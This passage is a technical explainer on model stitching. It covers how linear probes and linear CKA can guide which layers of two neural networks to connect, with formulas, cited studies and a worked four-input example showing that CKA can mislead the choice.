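# Linear probing and linear CKA as tools for choosing which layers of two neural networks to connect

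## Connecting two trained networks at chosen layers

Model stitching joins two trained neural networks into one. The first layers of one network process the input, and a small trained map converts their output into input for the last layers of the other network, which finish the computation. Researchers use stitching to test whether two networks have learned compatible internal features, and engineers use it to build new models from existing ones without training from scratch. Both uses require choosing which layer of the first network to connect to which layer of the second.

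Two measurements that take little compute can help in choosing which layers to connect. A linear probe measures how well a simple classifier can predict a set of classes from one layer's activations. Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, measures how similar two layers' activations are. Neither involves running the joined network, so a good score is at most a prediction that the connection will work.

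### Layers, activations and frozen networks

The neural networks considered here are chains of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list, in which each number is the activation of one unit. If we feed 10,000 images through a network and stack the outputs of a layer with 512 units, we get an activation matrix with 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row is the layer's output for one image, and each column contains one unit's activations across all the images. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call such a matrix the representation of the network at that layer.

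A convolutional layer, the standard component of many image networks, outputs a stack of grids called channels, each with one value per grid position. One way to arrange this output as a matrix is to give each position its own row, so that 100 images on an 8 by 8 grid yield 6,400 rows with one column per channel. A transformer outputs a separate vector for each token, which is a piece of text or a patch of an image. In both kinds of network, "layer" often means a block of several operations, and the layer counts below are counts of blocks.

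Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Freezing a network means keeping those weights fixed. The standard stitching set-up freezes both networks and trains only the map between them.

### How a stitched network works

The technique goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* by Lenc and Vedaldi (2014). To test whether separately trained networks capture the same visual information in different coordinates, they attached the first layers of several image networks to the last layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

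Lenc and Vedaldi's hybrid networks misclassified more than 99% of images when the two parts were connected directly. This is expected, because training doesn't determine which channel responds to which feature. The twelfth channel of one network may respond to vertical edges while the twelfth channel of the other responds to a colour. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore inserted a trainable stitching layer to remix the channels, and hybrids connected at the earliest layers then did about as well as AlexNet itself.

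Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, give a convenient notation. Let $f$ be the source network, whose early layers are kept, and $g$ the receiver network, whose later layers take over. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the source's layers up to and including layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$. With $T$ as the stitching layer, the stitched network is

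$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

The expression reads from right to left. If both networks have 12 layers, with $i = 6$ and $j = 8$, an input passes through the source's first six layers, then $T$, then layers 9 to 12 of the receiver. The receiver's first eight layers never run, so $T$ supplies a substitute for their output.

The stitching layer is usually an affine map, $T(a) = aM + b$, which multiplies the activations $a$ by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant vector $b$. The matrix need not be square, so the two layers can have different widths. For convolutional networks, $T$ is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same $M$ and $b$ at every position of the grid. Going from 64 channels to 128 takes 8,192 weights and 128 offsets, which is few by the standards of modern networks. If the two grids differ in size, a resizing step comes first. For transformers, $T$ applies the same $M$ and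 $b$ to every token.

The map is kept weak so that successful stitching is informative about the two networks. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that a sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn to turn any representation into any other. As a check, they stitched a randomly initialised network into a trained one and found that performance dropped heavily, especially at deep layers. This matters less to an engineer who only wants a working model, though a small map also takes less compute to train.

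### Fitting the map and judging the result

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways of finding $T$.

Task loss matching trains $T$ on the job that the stitched network is supposed to do. Labelled inputs run through the whole stitched network, a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ scores the errors, and gradient descent adjusts $M$ and $b$ alone:

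$$\min_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly replaced the correct labels with the receiver's own output probabilities, and saw no difference in their main observations. In either version, the error signal must pass back through all the receiver's later layers to reach $T$, which makes the method slow for large models.

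Direct matching ignores both the labels and the later layers. Let $A$ be the source's activation matrix at layer $i$ and $B$ the receiver's activation matrix at layer $j$, on the same inputs. Leaving the offset $b$ aside, the problem is one of least squares:

$$\min_{M} \; \lVert AM - B \rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the solution brings the mapped source activations as close as possible to the receiver's own. It can be computed without a training loop as $M = A^{\dagger}B$, where $A^{\dagger}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which generalises the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. Balogh and Jelasity needed only 100 sample images to compute $M$. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results from task loss matching when they started it at the least-squares solution.

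Direct matching counts every discrepancy by its size, whether or not the receiver's later layers are sensitive to it, so a small leftover error can do great damage if it pushes inputs across a decision boundary. Task loss matching avoids that problem, but it can find activations that produce the right answers while being unlike any the receiver produces on ordinary inputs. Balogh and Jelasity call such activations out-of-distribution and argue that task loss matching often finds them. If they are right, a stitched network can work well even when the two connected layers are not much alike, which makes similarity a less reliable guide to good pairs.

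Researchers usually measure success by relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own. If the stitched network classifies 81% of images correctly and the receiver alone classifies 90% correctly, the relative accuracy is 0.9. A value of 1 means the stitched network matches the receiver, but higher values are possible. In *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, a later and much larger study, Lenc and Vedaldi (2018) fed features from VGG16, a stronger image classifier, into AlexNet and raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 65.1%, a relative accuracy of about 1.13.

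### Other connections that need a pair of layers

Knowledge distillation, like stitching, can require matching layers across networks. In distillation, a small "student" network learns mainly to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", but many versions also pull the student's internal activations towards the teacher's, with a linear map in between where the widths differ. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, used 12-layer teachers and 3-layer students, so they had to choose which teacher layers to match. The student's weights are not frozen, so it can adapt to whichever layers are chosen, and one might expect the choice to matter less than in stitching. Yu and colleagues found that it mattered surprisingly little.

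Connecting two language models can also transfer a tool from one to the other, such as a probe that detects when a model is about to answer incorrectly, or a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Both tools are tied to the activations of a particular layer in a particular model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved such tools between models of different sizes with affine maps. They judged that training the maps on the language-modelling task itself would take more compute than necessary, so they fitted them mainly by reconstruction error, as in direct matching. To choose the layers, they fixed one in the first model and took the layer of the second that scored highest against it on SVCCA, an older similarity measure with the same purpose as CKA.

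A transferred probe only has to work on the mapped activations, so no later layers need to process them, whereas a transferred steering vector has to change what the later layers do. A score that picks good layers for transferring probes could therefore pick poor ones for transferring steering vectors.

### The cost of trying every pair

The surest way to find the best pair of layers is to build and test every stitched network. Two 12-layer networks offer 12 × 12 = 144 pairs, and another 144 if they swap roles. The number of pairs grows with the product of the depths and with each model added to the pool. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) only stitches from a smaller model into a larger one, but still counts 432 possible stitches among three 12-block image transformers and 1,152 in another family with 12, 24 and 24 blocks.

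Each pair of layers needs its own trained map. In their later study, Lenc and Vedaldi trained each map for seven passes over 200,000 images. At that rate, the 144 maps for one direction would take about 200 million image presentations.

Exhaustive search over pairs of layers is feasible for small networks. Lenc and Vedaldi trained and tested a whole grid of pairs when they stitched different architectures together, because there was no "obvious" place to join them. Sanyal and colleagues call exhaustive search computationally infeasible, which is a fairer description for large models and for projects that also fine-tune the stitched network. They fine-tune theirs for 50 epochs, or passes over the training data.

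Probes and CKA scale much better than training a stitching layer for every pair of layers. The number of probes grows with the number of layers, so the three 12-block transformers need 36 probes rather than 432 stitching layers. CKA requires each network to process one set of inputs once, and every score is then computed from the stored activations.

A layer-similarity or probing score is only worth computing if it chooses layers better than two simpler methods. The first is the relative-depth rule, which needs no computation and pairs layers at the same fraction of each network's depth, so layer 6 of a 12-layer network goes with layer 12 of a 24-layer one. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier work on mapping activations between language models fixed the layers in advance at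 roughly the same relative depth. The second is direct matching. Solving 144 least-squares problems takes far less computation than 144 training runs, and running the receiver's later layers on the results tests the connection itself rather than a proxy for it.

### Shortlisting with probes, then choosing with CKA

The procedure first trains a linear probe on each layer of the source network to predict the target classes, and keeps the layers where the probe does well. It then computes linear CKA between each of those layers and each layer of the receiver, and trains a stitching layer only for the pair with the highest value. If both networks have twelve layers and three source layers are kept, the procedure compares 36 pairs and trains one stitching layer instead of 144.

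*BioX-Bridge* (2025) connects chosen layers of two models trained on different kinds of biosignals, which are recordings of the body's activity. The bridge starts at the layer of one model that best predicts a set of pseudo-labels, which are labels generated by a model rather than by human annotators. The method then uses CKA to choose the layer of the other model where the bridge ends.

One way to choose the layers is to use linear probing to find where one network has useful information, then use linear CKA to find a layer with similar representations in the other. The two scores measure different things, so a high value on one does not make up for a low value on the other.

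A linear probe tests one layer against one set of labels. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study the role of individual layers within a network. High probe accuracy shows that a linear classifier can separate the classes at that layer. It does not measure anything about the receiver, which may encode the same classes quite differently. Bansal and colleagues object to probes as a measure of quality for roughly this reason, and add that early layers score badly even in good networks. A shortlist based on probe accuracy will therefore tend to favour late layers, even when an early connection would have worked.

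*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing layers across networks. CKA compares two layers without using labels, and it measures similarity whether or not that similarity is relevant to the task. Bansal and colleagues give the example of appending 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation. This lowers its CKA with the original, although a stitching layer could discard the extra columns.

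CKA is also symmetric, so exchanging the two layers leaves the score unchanged, but stitching results can depend on which network comes first. Lenc and Vedaldi got good results when they fed late features of ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, into the late layers of VGG16. In the opposite direction, every pair they tried failed, with error rates above 90%. No symmetric score could have predicted both outcomes, because it would be the same in both directions.

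The two directions differ in which layers have to finish the computation. Lenc and Vedaldi suspected that ResNet-50's later layers could not use VGG16's features because VGG16 lacks residual connections, the shortcuts that add a block's input back to its output. Whatever the true cause, a working connection depends on the receiver's later layers as well as on the two layers being joined, and neither probe accuracy nor CKA measures the effect of those later layers. Sanyal and colleagues try to address this with a score that includes how much the receiver's next block normally changes its input. They assume that a block that changes its input more can compensate for a larger mismatch.

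## How a linear probe scores one layer

A layer's score is the linear probe's accuracy on held-out examples. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed along the network, because probes take a reading at each layer without changing the network.

### Training and scoring the probe

The first step is to freeze the network, run labelled examples through it and store each layer's activations. Storing them saves time, since fitting a probe takes many passes over the data. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the network but read stored activations for 6,000 images per second from disk.

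The second step is to fit the classifier. For an activation vector $a$ and $K$ classes, the probe computes

$$p(a) = \mathrm{softmax}(aW + c)$$

The matrix $W$ has one column per class, so $aW + c$ is a list of $K$ numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. With two classes this is ordinary logistic regression. Training looks for the $W$ and $c$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(a_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

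where $p_{y_i}(a_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of example $i$. The first term, the cross-entropy, is small when those probabilities are high. The second is a regularisation term, which penalises large weights so that the probe is less able to fit accidents of the training examples. Alain and Bengio used no such term, which amounts to setting $\lambda = 0$, but many later studies include one. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

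The last step is to run the trained probe on held-out examples and report the share it classifies correctly.

Convolutional layers often output too many activations for a probe to use them all in practice. At one point in Inception v3, an image classifier, a single image produces 426,320 activations, so a probe for 1,000 classes would need about 426 million weights. Alain and Bengio reduced the number of inputs in two ways. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel's grid into one number. For Inception v3, they kept a random 1,000 activations per layer, which they admit is unfair to the larger layers.

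With transformers, researchers usually pool the token vectors by averaging them or keeping only one, and the better choice depends on the label. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for information about spelling. A word's last token predicted its last letter much better than the average over its tokens did, but the average was better for predicting the first letter. A stitching layer receives every token or grid position, so pooling can make a layer look less useful for a connection than it is.

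### What the score measures

A high score means that flat boundaries in activation space separate the classes well. A layer can score low even when its activations determine the class completely. This happens, for example, when the activations of one class form a ring around those of another, because no straight line separates the two.

Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can't contain more information about the correct class than the layer before it, because it computes its output from that layer alone. But probes on image classifiers tend to do better at deeper layers. The later layers rearrange the information into a form that a linear classifier can use, and the probe measures how far this rearrangement has progressed at each layer.

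For a probe trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, there is an exact formula. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, show that with $K$ equally large classes and no weight penalty the lowest possible loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) - \frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance matrix of the class averages. The trace is zero when all the classes have the same average. When every example equals its class average, the trace can reach $K-1$, which makes the loss zero. The loss therefore depends on how much of the spread lies between classes rather than within them.

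A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit classifier before any training, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An untrained network's answers are little better than guesses, so the classifier was not using the information the probe read. Showing that a network uses information requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, as Acharya and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

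### Linear maps, penalties and scaling

A probe without a weight penalty is unaffected by any invertible linear map of the activations. Suppose we replace every activation vector $a$ with $aV$, where $V$ is an invertible matrix. A probe with weights $W' = V^{-1}W$ then computes

$$(aV)W' + c = aVV^{-1}W + c = aW + c$$

so it makes the same predictions as before. Every classifier that was available for the old activations is available for the new ones, with the same loss, and the best achievable loss can't change. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove this for any model in which the input appears only multiplied by a trained matrix, provided that there is a single best fit.

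This suits stitching because an affine stitching layer can absorb the factor $V^{-1}$ in the same way. Such a change of coordinates therefore affects neither the probe nor what the stitching layer can achieve.

The weight penalty breaks the invariance, because $V^{-1}W$ and $W$ generally differ in size. If we halve the activations of one unit, its weights must double to have the same effect, and their contribution to the penalty quadruples. A penalised probe therefore relies less on units with small activations, even if they are informative. Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections, do not change the squared penalty above. Xu and Liu state the full invariance for a loss that includes a weight penalty, but it holds only when that penalty is zero.

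A common remedy is to standardise the activations by shifting and rescaling each unit to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training examples, so that the units' original scales no longer matter. But this also enlarges units that carry mostly noise, and it makes the score depend on which directions the units represent, so rotating the activations can change it.

Stopping training early has an effect similar to a penalty. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* explains that gradient descent on a linear model first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, so an early stop leaves the directions in which they vary little underused.

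### What the score takes for granted

A linear probe needs enough training examples for the width of the layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the rows of the activation matrix $A$ are linearly independent, then $AW = Y$ has a solution for any table of labels $Y$, so the probe can fit the training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Therefore, only held-out accuracy counts, and pooling or a weight penalty becomes important for wide layers.

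The labels must also match the later task. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten transformers for 58 properties of words and found that the best layers for reading a word's frequency came earlier than the best layers for reading its emotional tone. A layer chosen with one set of labels may therefore be the wrong one for another. In *BioX-Bridge* the labels come from a model, so that model's mistakes can also affect which layer is chosen.

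Sometimes a trivial feature of the input predicts the labels. In the first version of their letter-counting task, Acharya and colleagues found that words with high counts tended to be long, and that a word's length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The probes outperformed the best predictor based only on simple facts about the word, such as its length, in just 2 of the 16 models.

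Finally, the test inputs should resemble those that the stitched network will receive, without repeating the training inputs. In an early trial with about 100 words, Acharya and colleagues let the same words appear in both training and test data. A probe for a word's most frequent letter then scored 100%, peaking at layer 2, because it had memorised the words. When they kept the test words out of training, accuracy fell to 36%, barely above the 31% from always guessing the most common answer. The real signal appeared only when they used a pool of 6,000 words, and a probe reached 85% on new words. The surrounding text also matters, as Tikhomirova and Wulff found peaks in later layers for isolated words than for words in sentences.

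### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a simple probe can learn part of a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

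On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe still memorised many of the random tags. Limiting $W$ to rank 10, which makes the probe's predictions depend on only ten directions, reduced accuracy on the random tags to 64.0% and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

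*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural because they give each word a fixed random tag, so pure memorisation solves them best, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite.

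It is also unclear how to apply this control to images. A probe can reuse a memorised word tag on the test set because words recur, but each image normally appears once. If we randomly shuffle image labels, no probe can do better than chance on new images, so we learn very little by subtracting the control score.

Tikhomirova and Wulff met a related problem when predicting ratings of words. They used shuffled ratings as the control and tested the probe on words it had not been trained on. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts, which is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. With shuffled ratings, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity subtracts this control score, so a negative control raises it, and raises it most where the probe overfits most. For the encoder models in the study, such as BERT, the best layer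 was in the last fifth of the layers in 30% of cases by plain $R^2$ but in only 7% by selectivity.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a layer by how little data a probe needs to learn the task. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, so lower is better.

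In the version that is easier to compute, called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, the price of a blind guess among $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain after each block. Call the blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, let $n_1$ be the number of labels in the first, and write $q_k(i)$ for the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_k$ gives to the correct label of example $i$. The total is

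$$n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_k(i)}$$

A probe that predicts well after seeing little data keeps the total low.

Voita and Titov compared accuracy with description length on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. On the word vectors below the first layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). Description length was greater for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), as it should be. Accuracy was also too unstable to rank ELMo's two main layers. With one random seed, layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38%. Description length ranked the layers in the same order with every seed. A linear probe should vary less between seeds because its loss is convex, but the choice of examples can just as easily produce a gap of a tenth of a point.

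The checks do not agree on which of the two layers is better:

| Score for part-of-speech tags in ELMo | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code, probe with two hidden layers (Voita and Titov) | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to tell apart in layer 1, and that the probe uses this. Selectivity penalizes layer 1 for it, which is reasonable when testing whether a layer represents grammar. This may be the wrong correction when choosing a connection, because the later layers of the other network may well need information about which word they are processing.

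### Comparing with an untrained network

Another check is to probe the same architecture with random weights. In Voita and Titov's tests on a larger set of part-of-speech data, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and a version with random weights above the word vectors scored 95.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on what those layers had learned.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, compared trained and untrained versions of six models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. On sleep staging, the untrained version equalled or beat the trained one for three of the six. In one of the models, which they had built themselves, an early layer scored about 0.2 higher than the output layer at detecting imagined movements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The untrained version showed the same peak, so the architecture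 had produced it. One untrained copy is not always enough for this comparison, because the scores of two copies with different random weights differed by 0.03 on average and by as much as 0.115.

Such peaks can mislead someone choosing where to connect two networks. Bansal and colleagues found that untrained networks stitch badly, so being able to read the classes from a layer is not enough to make a connection work.

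### Choosing the layer on separate data

If we probe twelve layers and report the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, because the highest of several noisy numbers has usually had some luck. The standard solution is to choose the layer on a validation set and then score it once on the test set. Jeon and colleagues write $M_s$ for the probe's score at layer $s$ and define the selection penalty as

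$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \arg\max_s M_s^{\text{val}}$$

Over 36 combinations of model, dataset and starting weights, the best test score at any layer exceeded the test score at the layer picked on validation data by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of the 36, an intermediate layer chosen on test data appeared to beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data scored lower than the output layer.

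Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller bias, between 0.001 and 0.019 per task. They divided the words into three groups and chose the layer for each group using the other two. However, the probes used to choose a layer had partly trained on the group held back for testing, so the true bias may be somewhat larger. Sample size still probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. One of the EEG datasets had only 159 test recordings, from four people, whereas Acharya and colleagues used about 800 examples per task and averaged over 16 models.

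For someone choosing a layer to connect, an inflated score does less harm than a choice that changes with the data split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected 16 times and layer 29 was selected 13 times, with the rest spread over other layers. When results vary this much, shortlisting several layers makes more sense than trusting the top one. The final test of the stitched network then needs examples that were not used to choose the layers.

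### Why the best-scoring layer can connect badly

A probe scores a layer on how well it separates the classes, so a layer can score well even if it has lost other information. In the last layers of a classifier, the activations of each class tend to gather around their average, which is called neural collapse. A fully collapsed layer gets the best possible score under Xu and Liu's formula. Yet Xu and Liu cite several earlier studies in which networks with more collapsed features did better on their original task and worse on new ones, apparently because differences within each class had disappeared.

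Once the source network has removed differences between inputs, a stitching layer can't restore them. If photographs of two dog breeds produce the same activations in the source network, those activations will still be the same after any affine map, and a receiver network that has to tell the breeds apart will fail. Real networks remove differences within a class only partly. In a ResNet-50 that Xu and Liu trained, the variation within classes shrank along the directions that separate the class averages but grew along others, so some detail may survive for the stitching layer to use.

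When both networks sort inputs into the same classes, a network stitched from a collapsed layer can have high accuracy. The source has already classified the input, so the stitching layer only has to pass on activations that the receiver will assign to the right class. The receiver's later layers contribute almost nothing to this accuracy, even though the connection looks successful.

An earlier layer with a lower probe score may keep more of what the receiver needs, but we can't determine this from a probe on the source network alone. Some methods also train probes on the receiver and compare the two sets of predicted probabilities. This comparison takes the receiver into account, but it only tests how the two networks represent the chosen classes.

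## How linear CKA compares two layers

Linear CKA measures whether the same pairs of inputs lie close together in both layers. We can't compare the layers unit by unit, because the units of separately trained networks don't match up. Instead, we give both networks the same images, measure how similar image 3 is to image 17 in each layer, do the same for every other pair, and see whether the two sets of measurements agree.

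### From activations to a score

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of a source layer and a receiver layer on the same $n$ inputs. We first centre each column by subtracting that unit's mean activation over the inputs. Without this step, an offset common to all inputs would make every pair of layers look similar. Centring removes nothing relevant, because a stitching layer can add or remove such an offset through its constant vector $b$.

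We then compute two matrices with one row and one column per input:

$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the source's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when both inputs differ from the average in the same direction, and negative when they differ in opposite directions. The score treats $K$ and $L$ as two long lists of $n^2$ numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

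$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The same number can be computed from the units instead of the inputs. Because $K$ and $L$ are symmetric, the numerator is the trace of their product, and moving a factor from the end of a trace to the front doesn't change it:

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^{\top}XX^{\top}Y) = \lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$$

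Comparing each layer with itself in the same way turns the denominator into two more norms, which gives the form that most papers print:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ is proportional to the covariance between one unit of the receiver and one unit of the source. The score is therefore 0 when no unit in one layer is correlated with any unit in the other, and it cannot be negative. It reaches 1 when $K$ and $L$ are proportional. The second form also takes less computation when there are more inputs than units. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 512 units, $K$ has 100 million entries and $Y^{\top}X$ has about 262,000.

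A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and linear CKA uses the dot product. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* tests a kernel that gives more weight to small distances as well as the linear one, and reports similar results in most experiments. Up to a constant factor, the numerator is an estimate of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians use to test whether two variables are independent. CKA is HSIC divided by a normalising term, and linear CKA is the same as an older statistic, the RV coefficient.

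### Why high-variance directions dominate

A layer's principal components are the directions along which its activations vary most, in order of variance. Let $q_i$ be a list of $n$ numbers, scaled to length 1, that gives each input's position along the source's $i$-th component, and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to the variance along that component. Let $r_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the receiver. Then

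$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(q_i^{\top}r_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The squared term measures how similarly two components order the inputs, and the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ weights that agreement. If a layer's activations spread three times as far along one direction as along another, their variance along the first is nine times as large, and the first direction gets 81 times as much weight as the second when the layer is compared with itself.

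*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) concludes that CKA is insensitive to meaningful differences in low-variance principal components. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which the first component carries nearly all the variance in both layers. CKA then reduces to $(q_1^{\top}r_1)^2$, which depends only on the two first components. Because CKA weights components by variance, a single input with extreme activations can also change the score drastically.

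This weighting helps if the receiver's later layers mainly need the large components. Some evidence suggests that these components can carry the information that distinguishes classes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that the networks shared mostly their largest components. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions. But Klabunde and colleagues found that removing principal components from a layer could cut a model's accuracy by over 15 percent while CKA still rated the altered layer as highly similar to the original.

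### An example with four inputs

A small example shows how far the score can depart from what a connection needs. Take four inputs and the two lists

$$u = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \qquad v = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$$

Both have length 1 and average 0, and they are uncorrelated. The label of each input is the sign of its entry in $v$. Now consider three layers, $X = [3u, v]$, $Y = [3u]$ and $Z = [u, 3v]$:

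| Input | Label | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | − | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | (0.5, −1.5) |
| 3 | + | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 4 | − | (−1.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | (−0.5, −1.5) |

In layer $Y$, inputs 1 and 2 have the same activation but different labels, as do inputs 3 and 4, so no classifier can predict the label from $Y$ better than chance. In layers $X$ and $Z$, the second unit encodes the label, and a linear probe can predict it perfectly.

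To compare $X$ with $Y$, we need three products:

$$X^{\top}X = \begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^{\top}Y = (9), \qquad Y^{\top}X = (9 \;\; 0)$$

Their norms are $\sqrt{82}$, 9 and 9, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{81}{9\sqrt{82}} = \frac{9}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 0.994$$

For $X$ and $Z$, the matrix $Z^{\top}Z$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and again has norm $\sqrt{82}$, while $Z^{\top}X$ has 3 and 3 on its diagonal:

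$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Z) = \frac{3^2+3^2}{\sqrt{82}\,\sqrt{82}} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22$$

These numbers come from the similarity matrices. The dot products of input 1 with inputs 1 to 4 are (2.5, 2, −2, −2.5) in $X$, (2.25, 2.25, −2.25, −2.25) in $Y$ and (2.5, −2, 2, −2.5) in $Z$. Of the other three inputs, input 2 is the most similar to input 1 in $X$ and $Y$, while input 3, which has the same label as input 1, is the most similar in $Z$.

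Yet $X$ and $Z$ contain exactly the same information. Dividing the first unit of $X$ by 3 and multiplying the second by 3 produces $Z$:

$$X\begin{pmatrix}1/3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = [u, 3v] = Z$$

A stitching layer could learn this map and connect the two layers without error, even though their CKA is only 0.22. $X$ and $Y$ have a CKA of 0.994, but no stitching layer could recover $X$ from $Y$.

If $Y$ belongs to the source, probing the source layers first would rule it out. If $Y$ belongs to the receiver, the shortlisting procedure wouldn't detect the problem, because it never probes the receiver. It would rank $Y$ above $Z$ as the place to connect $X$, even though the receiver's later layers can't learn the label from $Y$.

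### Which changes leave the score unaltered

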